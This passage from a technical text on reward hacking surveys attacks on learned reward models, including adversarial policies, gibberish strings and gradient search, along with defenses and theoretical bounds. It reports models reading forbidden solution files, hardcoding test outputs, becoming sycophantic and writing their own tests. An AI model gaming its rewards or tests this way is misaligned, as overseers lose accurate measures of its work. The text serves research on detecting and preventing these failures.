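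Discarding bad tasks can take less work than repairing them. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had a program review the public TMax collection for eight kinds of problem, such as weak tests and tests that did not match the task description. It flagged more than 60% of the environments. Removing these, along with tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, left less than 30% of the collection. Training on this smaller set, with an added penalty for repetitive behavior, increased the gains from training by 106% on one benchmark and 30% on another. The program did not run the environments, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it flags some sound tasks and misses some flawed ones.

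Screening continues after training starts, because a model may find exploits the earlier attackers missed. In the Xiaomi run, for most coding tasks, a grading agent compared the attempts and set the reward to zero for any it confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout the run. The true share could be higher, since this figure excludes exploits the reviewers did not recognize.

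A developer can estimate how much a reviewer misses by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put each task's solution and tests in a folder that the agent was not supposed to open, and software recorded every access. GPT-5.6-Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks, and in 15.9% when the prompt warned it in general terms to avoid unintended solutions. A developer could give a reviewer the same trajectories, withhold the access records, and count how many of the known cases the reviewer catches. The result would apply only to exploits like the planted ones, and copying from a forbidden folder may be easier to recognize than a program that is subtly wrong.

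## Attacking learned reward models before training on them

No program can check whether a summary is clear or an apology is tactful. For tasks like these, developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like any proxy, a reward model can give high scores to bad answers, so developers can search for such answers before training on it.

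### Why accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough

A reward model learns from preference pairs. For each prompt x, a person has marked one answer, y_w, as better than another, y_l. The standard method uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

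P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the network to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))]

If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

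The loss depends only on answers in the data. Benchmarks such as RewardBench are similarly limited, because they mainly measure how often a reward model scores the better of some given answers higher. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words, word fragments and symbols) allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token answers, and a dataset can include almost none of them. A reward model that ranks every ordinary pair correctly can still give its highest score to a meaningless string, just as a reward with a near-perfect Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can have the wrong optimum.

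Reward models can give high scores to wrong answers even when a fluent model wrote them. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N tends to bring the chosen answer closer to the reward model's maximum. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A developer can run this test without training anything, but it needs questions with known answers, and it can't find exploits that appear in fewer than about one in several hundred answers.

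### Scoring every one-token answer

If answers are only one token long, a program can score all of them and find the true optimum. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) for ten open reward models, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

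One 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest score to "LOVE". Its top ten also included "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realization that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest scores went to slurs and words about rape and murder. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code. It gave "Homosexuals" its second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in the rejected answers in the training data.

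They also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 users had judged thousands of people, things and ideas in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a reward model and the users, and 0.55 between two reward models. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The website's users are not a representative sample, so the correlation between them and the models is hard to interpret. The disagreement between models doesn't depend on the users, and it means a developer has to test the particular reward model they will use in training.

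Exhaustive search becomes impossible after a few tokens, so for longer answers Christian's team used the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the best single token had scored 4.56. A three-token answer, the word "LIFE" with asterisks for bold type and a full stop, scored 9.45. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, the search found an answer that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. This search may miss the maximum, but any score it finds is a lower bound on it.

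### Training a policy to attack

Reinforcement learning can search among much longer answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, present a method called Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write answers that a reward model overrates. As in the search of a simulator, the attacker needs a separate measure of bad behavior. Adv-RM uses a second reward model, because two reward models often disagree about unfamiliar answers. Let R₁ be the reward model under attack and R₂ the second one. The attacker's task is to

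maximize E[R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)] subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's answers to prompt x. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that R₂ scores very low. The threshold ensures that R₁ still scores those answers above average. In one test, removing the threshold lowered the success rate from 93% to 0%.

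This threshold is much lower than the one in the simulator search, which kept only near-optimal policies. A successful attack therefore proves that R₁ scores a bad answer above ordinary ones, but that score may be far below R₁'s maximum.

Bukharin's team attacked three reward models that had done well on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer but the judge preferred the other one. Four people judged 50 answers from each method.

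| Reward model | Success, judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B | What it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Missing punctuation |

Training a policy on the reward model alone, for three times the usual number of steps, produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time, according to human judges. Many of the policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Someone who relied on Llama 405B as the judge would have considered the second reward model fairly robust, although people judged most of the attacks on it successful.

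Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. Adv-RM also misses bad answers that both R₁ and R₂ overrate, and such answers are likely when the two models were trained on the same data.

### Looking for readable mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for fluent answers with the wrong score and do not need a second reward model. Their method, REFORM, starts from a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, the program takes the most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximizes

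r + α log π

where r is the reward model's score for the answer so far with that token added, π is the probability the language model gives the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. If the finished answer outscores the answer that people preferred, it is a counterexample. A second search starts from a well-behaved model and looks for good answers with low scores.

Two other language models checked whether the answers were really good or bad. REFORM found underrated good answers more effectively than random edits or prompts that asked a language model to vary chosen attributes. It had no advantage in finding overrated bad answers, which matter more for the optimum because training moves toward whatever scores highest. An underrated good answer changes the optimum only if no other good answer scores as high as the highest-scoring bad one.

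REFORM also scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on complete ones, so it may discard a token that would have led to a successful attack.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The widest search, in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), includes unreadable text. A language model writes an answer, and a program turns it into nonsense by replacing each token with another according to a fixed rule. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score well after the replacement. The attacker needs the reward model's scores but not its weights.

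The researchers tried two replacement rules on two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. The one based on Llama had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They tested each attack on 100 prompts, with eight answers per prompt.

| Type of answer | Llama-based model, average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model, average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
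| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, first rule | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second rule | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

On a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward models do not give high scores to nonsense in general. Under the second rule, the attacker's answers before training averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's. A developer who tried a few thousand random strings would have found nothing wrong.

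A length limit could also have hidden the problem. When Zhang and colleagues cut the first rule's answers to 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average rose above 30.

As with OpenAI's boat, the comparison proves that answers like GPT-5's are not optimal, but it does not prove that the gibberish is optimal. GPT-5's answers were not optimized for these scores, so other readable answers may score higher than they do.

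### Whether a fluent model would find these exploits

RLHF usually starts from a fluent model and includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that model's. The gibberish attack had no KL penalty, and the replacement rule produced the gibberish, so the language model never had to. In ordinary training, the policy would have to write such strings itself. A fluent model gives them almost no probability, so it may never sample one and receive the high reward. If it did, writing them often would incur a large KL penalty.

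Completely unreadable exploits are therefore unlikely to appear in a short training run with a substantial penalty. But this protection comes from the training setup, and the reward model still has the fault. Weakening the penalty or training for much longer reduces the protection. Using the same reward model to filter text from other sources removes it entirely, since an outsider could submit any string.

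Partly unreadable answers are easier to reach. The Adv-RM attacker started as an ordinary Llama model with no replacement rule and still learned to put gibberish in the middle of long answers.

Fully readable exploits are the greater danger because a fluent model already writes them. All the wrong answers that best-of-N sampling selected came from a model not trained on the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a KL penalty reduces cheating on coding tasks, such as hardcoding the outputs that visible tests expect. A Llama model cheated in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after training without the penalty, and 43.7% after training with it.

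A developer should first attack the reward model using the starting model and KL penalty planned for the real run, then repeat the attack without the penalty to see how much safety depends on the penalty.

### Retraining on successful attacks

A repaired reward model, like any repaired reward, needs to be searched again for exploits. Bukharin and colleagues repaired reward models by adding about 1,000 preference pairs to the training data. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the ordinary starting model and the rejected one from the attacker, so the pairs needed no human labeling. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it with Adv-RM, and added the new failures to the data. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

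Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one, even though the repaired model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.29 to 83.99. The process took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF. Adding many more attack examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

The second attack used the same method as the first, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model would resist a different method. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this for reward models and search ranking models. Their attacks included misspellings, token swaps chosen with gradients, more natural word substitutions, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. Training against one attack often failed to protect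 against others. Combining several kinds of training gave stronger protection, sometimes stronger than training designed for the specific attack.

The size of an attack's search also matters. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits per text with 256 candidates in each round, or about 131,000 candidates in total. With smaller searches, the models looked more robust than they were.

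Pathmanathan and Huang also retrained their reward models, using counterexamples built from 5% of the original pairs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another, or about three and nine pairs out of 512. They tested the retrained models on four fixed changes to the text: extra length, repetition, misspelled harmful words and capitalized harmful words. The retrained models were more robust on average, though slightly less so to capitalization. They did not repeat their search for counterexamples on the retrained models, so new ones may be just as easy to find.

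### An auditor that reduces the reward

Beigi's team left the reward model unchanged and trained a second network, the auditor, to detect exploits from the reward model's internal activations. At the same time, they trained an attacking language model to earn high scores without the auditor detecting an exploit.

The auditor needed examples of exploits, but some of the attacker's high-scoring answers were good. To separate the two, the method uses the change in activations from the rejected answer to the preferred one in each preference pair as a direction of improvement. If the attacker's answer outscores the preferred answer without moving in that direction, the method treats it as a likely exploit.

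In the main training run, the policy receives the reward

R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets how strongly its doubts count. In a test on 1,000 answers with high scores, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, answers with these values would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula requires scores that are not negative. Otherwise, a doubtful answer with a score of −2 would move up toward zero, and the auditor would be rewarding it.

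The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The sycophancy rate is how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed.

| Training | Sycophancy | Summary length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
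| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The model trained with the auditor was also almost as helpful as the one trained on the original reward, and it solved slightly more coding problems. But it still cheated almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained the auditor against an adaptive attacker and then froze it, but they don't report training a new attacker against the frozen version. They argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the auditor than an attacker does, but a new kind of exploit could still get past it. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random genuine answer above a random exploit) of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for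 transfer between coding and either of these, where 0.5 is guessing.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues developed a defense that needs no examples of attacks. They trained a small network P to predict the reward model's internal activations T on the language model's typical answers. P predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so its error serves as a penalty:

R(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

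They trained P only on GSM8K and then used the penalized score to choose among 512 answers. They also tried ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the smallest penalty.

| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

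In one GSM8K example, the penalty moved a long, wrong solution from first place among 1,000 answers to 996th. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model entirely and picking the most familiar answer worked best. When a reward model is this unreliable, replacing it is probably better than adding a penalty.

A more accurate predictor worked slightly worse because it also predicted the activations of strange answers well. Penalizing unfamiliarity can also rule out an unusual answer that is better than the typical ones.

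The researchers tested the penalty only on answers sampled from an ordinary language model and did not train an attacker against it. An attacker could treat the penalized score as a new reward and look for bad answers that produce familiar activations.

### Repairing the policy and the reward model together

The language model that a developer plans to train (the policy) may already behave badly, and the reward model may give that behavior a high score. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts where this happens. An attacking language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that looks legitimate, then writes one harmful and one safe answer. The system checks whether the policy complies with the request and whether the reward model scores the harmful answer too high.

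The first step repairs the reward model using the cases it scored wrongly. The second step trains the policy on the repaired reward, using the prompts the policy had handled badly. If the order were reversed, the policy would train on a reward that was still high for some harmful answers.

Liang's team tested this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%, compared with 88% after training on a larger, general safety dataset. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. When the researchers repaired only the policy, using data from the same attacker, the share of safe answers reached 86%. That run used 3,000 examples instead of 4,000, so leaving the reward model unrepaired may not explain the whole gap.

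Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again with the same method, and the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The remaining failures often involved ambiguous requests, where further training would probably cause more wrong refusals. The attacks used single, coherent requests, and the researchers state that the method does not cover attacks that append optimized token strings to a prompt. ARES searches across many prompts but tests the reward model on only a few answers to each. A reward model that passes could still give its highest score to an untested answer, so a developer would need to combine ARES with a search over answers, such as Adv-RM.

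## How far the guarantees carry over to learned rewards

A designer can prove that every optimal policy for the cleaning robot cleans once and stops. A comparable proof isn't possible for a language model trained on a reward model, because the exact check relies on four assumptions that usually fail for large systems.

| Assumption of the exact check | How it fails | What a designer can still do |
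|---|---|---|
| The designer knows the transition probabilities | A simulator or learned model contains errors, which can reverse the order of two policies | Limit the size of the reversal |
| A program can list all the states | There are too many states to solve or check | Search, sample, or settle for an approximate certificate |
| The designer can read the reward | A reward model's errors can lie anywhere in a large network | Measure the average error and limit how far the policy moves from the data |
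| Training reaches the optimum | The policy may stop short of an exploit or learn another goal | Study the training itself |

The first problem affects agents that use tools or interact with people, but not a chatbot that writes a single answer, because the chatbot's environment only adds each token to the text.

### From an error in the reward to a loss of return

Suppose a learned reward R̂ differs from the true reward R by at most ε on every step. As with a candidate and a trusted reward, a policy's returns under the two, J and Ĵ, then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). To see why the second bound follows from the first, let π∗ be the truly optimal policy and π̂ the optimal policy for the learned reward. Then

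J(π∗) ≤ Ĵ(π∗) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps replace one reward with the other, and the middle step holds because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. If the task consists of a single answer, the regret is at most 2ε.

Developers can't measure a reward model's largest error over all possible answers. They can only estimate its average error on data. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data that comes from state s and action a, and let d_π(s, a) be the share of a policy's discounted visits. If the average error on the data is ε, then

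|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ C_π ε/(1 − γ), where C_π is the largest value of d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a)

because no error counts more than C_π times as much under the policy as it does in the data. The same three steps then limit the regret to (C_π∗ + C_π̂) ε/(1 − γ). C_π is a coverage coefficient. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, C_π is infinite and the bound says nothing.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which it overrates by 10. The starting model writes this answer once in a million attempts, so the mistake adds 0.00001 to the average error, and a test on 10,000 sampled answers would miss it 99% of the time. But if this answer has the highest score, the optimal policy always gives it. That is a million times as often as the starting model does, so C_π is 1,000,000, and the policy's expected score is 10 too high. If the answer scores only slightly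 higher than the next-best one, the policy loses nearly 10 in true reward.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that multiplies the reward model's error on its training data by a coverage factor, which grows as the policy moves away from that data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar result and notes that the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even when all rewards are bounded. It also derives a way to sample answers for labeling that keeps an upper bound on the regret small. For best-of-N sampling, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the smallest regret that can be guaranteed is about ε^(2/3), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. An ε of 0.001 would then allow a regret of around 0.01.

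More data doesn't always shrink ε, because some of the error can come from a wrong model of how people act on their preferences. Methods that learn a reward from people's behavior need such a model, and Skalse and Abate argue that it will never be completely right outside very narrow tasks. Most of these methods assume, for instance, that people discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk, while behavioral research suggests otherwise.

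### What a KL penalty does to a rare, overrated answer

Developers usually limit coverage problems with a KL penalty. The training objective becomes E[R̂(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting model and KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives. The optimal policy has a simple formula:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(R̂(y)/β) / Z

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that π_β is the only optimum. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β), where Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π_β add up to 1. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π = π_β and negative otherwise.

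Now suppose the reward model gives the one-in-a-million answer a score of 10 and every other answer a score of 0.

| β | Factor by which the penalty lets the answer's odds grow | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

If a bad answer has a starting probability of one in a million and scores 10 higher than the alternatives, the model gives it occasionally at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.5. A policy that always gives this answer has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 from the starting model, so the penalty is 13.8 at β = 1, which exceeds the gain of 10, but only 6.9 at β = 0.5. In general, an answer with starting probability p and a score lead of g becomes the model's main output when β falls below about g/log(1/p). A KL penalty therefore blocks unreadable strings, whose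 p is tiny, better than it blocks fluent mistakes.

Best-of-N sampling limits rare answers in a similar way. The chance that the bad answer is among the samples is 0.05% with N = 512 and 63% with N = 1,000,000.

The formula assumes the policy chooses the entire answer, which is wrong for an agent whose tools respond at random. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the agent has only one possible action and then receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every policy has an expected reward of 0.5. Applied to whole trajectories with β = 1, the formula would raise the chance of receiving 1 to 73%, although the agent has no control over it. For such agents, a designer has to calculate the optimum step by step and leave the environment's probabilities unchanged.

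### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model may overrate many answers, some of them enormously. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can then fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

Suppose the starting model's answers score above x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. A new policy could behave as before on 99% of prompts and give answers scoring above 1,000 on the other 1%. This raises the average score by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08 from the starting model. If the policy instead gives answers scoring above 100,000 on 0.01% of prompts, the average still rises by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.0013. A policy can therefore reach any average score at an arbitrarily small divergence by giving even higher-scoring answers on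 even fewer prompts. If the answers' true value is not heavy-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the starting model.

Kwa and his coauthors also proved that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit if true value and error are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit. They doubt that the independence condition holds in practice.

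To see which case applies, they scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring texts. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average score only 0.026 higher. By the rule above, that text would take over only if β were below about 0.002.

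The later gibberish attacks on newer reward models produced far higher scores than ordinary or random text receives, so sampling is a poor way to learn about the extremes. Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails but not the one-in-a-million answer, since that answer scored only 10.

### Guarantees from correlation

A uniform bound on the error is unrealistic for most proxies, because they can be wrong by any amount in situations their designers never considered. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero on the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

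Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy π₀, and multiply all returns by 1 − γ so that they are averages per step. Then

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/r) { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)]/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

where χ² is the average of d_π(s, a)/d_π₀(s, a) − 1 over the new policy's visits. The true return must improve if the proxy return rises by more than the square-root term. The bound requires that π never does anything the base policy never does.

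This bound gives the right result for the one-in-a-million answer. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1, overrating that answer by 10 still leaves a correlation of about 0.99995. For the policy that always gives that answer, χ² is 999,999 and the square-root term is about 10, which matches the overrating. A near-perfect correlation on ordinary answers therefore guarantees nothing about a policy this far from them.

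The theorem suggests penalizing √χ² instead of the KL divergence, and comparing how often policies visit each state, not just which actions they take there. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but it gradually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

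Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments. The table gives median true returns, with higher values better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
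| χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results, and the χ² penalty did better everywhere, although only slightly for the chatbot. These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true return, and a designer couldn't identify that strength without the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength of σ̂√(1 − r²), but estimating r requires some true labels. The pandemic result also shows that a policy can beat the base policy and still be far from the true optimum.

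### How much optimization a reward model can take

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a language model is optimized against a reward model. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment to compute the "true" reward. This reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then leveled off and fell. Researchers call the later phase overoptimization. The best-of-N accuracies that Yu and colleagues measured against correct answers also rose and then fell as N grew.

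The curve need not have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Overoptimization can also happen without training. In one of Wahi's examples, rewriting a prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge preferred, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

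Gao's team found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the largest gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their theory assumes that the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a policy with divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the expected best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average. Optimizing much beyond K ≈ log M therefore exploits the reward model's errors more than what it has learned correctly.

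One test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, but log M without the square root, where M is the number of comparisons, explained almost as much (99.0%). With noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M for both larger proxies. Under this rule, extra data helps little, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%. The rule describes average gains, so it doesn't rule out a single rare answer with a very high score.

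### Errors in the model of the environment

A designer can also compute the wrong optimum for a correct reward by using an inaccurate model. For the cleaning robot, a wrong estimate of how often attempts to dump succeed was enough to reverse the choice between stopping and dumping forever.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable. It calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, just as hackable rewards do. If a policy set contains an open set, the two models are exploitable unless they rank all its policies the same way or one of them ties them all. As with hackable rewards, considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

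The proof for rewards does not carry over, because expected return isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the models are exploitable. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise in the same directions, and the paper shows that the models must rank all policies alike.

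A designer can still limit the size of a reversal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every state and action, the two models' probabilities for any set of next states differ by at most δ. Let h = 1/(1 − γ). Rearranging the paper's result, no two policies can have opposite orders with a gap of more than ε under both models, where

ε = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, ε is 0.09, which is about 1% of the highest possible return. With the same δ and γ = 0.99, ε is 9.0, or 9% of the highest possible return. The paper proves that this limit is tight, so a designer who checks a reward in an approximate model needs much more accurate probabilities for long tasks than for short ones.

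### When exploits take over during training

Even if a reward's optimum is an exploit, training may take a long time to reach it or may never reach it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tried to predict when exploits take over. It recorded 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters solved programming problems with a known loophole. In most runs the model could write its own tests, and in the rest it could hard-code the examples in the prompt. Either exploit earned as much as a correct solution, so the reward failed the "every optimal policy" criterion in every run. The study measured onset, the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are exploits.

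Models that cheated more before training did not always reach the onset sooner. Allowing more attempts per problem and putting easy problems first both made the onset come earlier. The learning rate also affected its timing, but none of these settings changes which answers receive the highest reward.

SimHack is a small simulator that stores, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other result. It draws random attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from real runs, including how rewarding an exploit on one problem changes the chance of exploits on others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for eight training setups of the larger one.

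| Method | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |

They then used the simulator to choose among orderings of the problems. In real training, the four orderings they chose delayed the exploit's onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. This gives a developer more time to stop training, but the loophole remains. The method also needs a detector for the exploit and earlier runs on the same problems, so it can't predict the onset of an exploit that nobody has noticed.

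Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied tests that accidentally accept wrong programs. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from the programming benchmark MBPP. Half of the runs used the original tests for the reward, about three per task, and the other half used about 105 additional tests per task. The runs lasted 400 steps and had no KL penalty.

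About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the additional tests. A later audit found that roughly half of those were wrong, while the rest mostly failed because of faults in the additional tests. Yet on held-out tasks, the models trained with the original tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. The share of wrong programs didn't grow during training, or in 800-step runs with two other small models, though for one of them the experiment could have missed a moderate rise.

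The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for more. Zhang could also predict where the mistakes would be by sampling 16 answers per task before training and estimating how often the original tests accept wrong programs. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the mistakes rewarded during training. A developer could use this small audit to decide which tests to repair first.

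A likely reason the two studies differ is that writing one's own tests works on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem encourages it on all the others, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's study were specific to their tasks. Zhang's models and runs were small, so the result doesn't show that larger models would also fail to exploit such faults.

### Learning another goal from a correct reward

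Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct and training reaches its optimum. Suppose a cleaning robot trains only in rooms where the dirt lies under the window. The policies "find the dirt and clean it" and "go to the window and clean there" produce the same trajectories in these rooms, so both earn the optimal return, and the reward doesn't determine which one the robot learns. In a room with dirt by the door, the second policy cleans the wrong spot. The simulated mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese made this kind of mistake.

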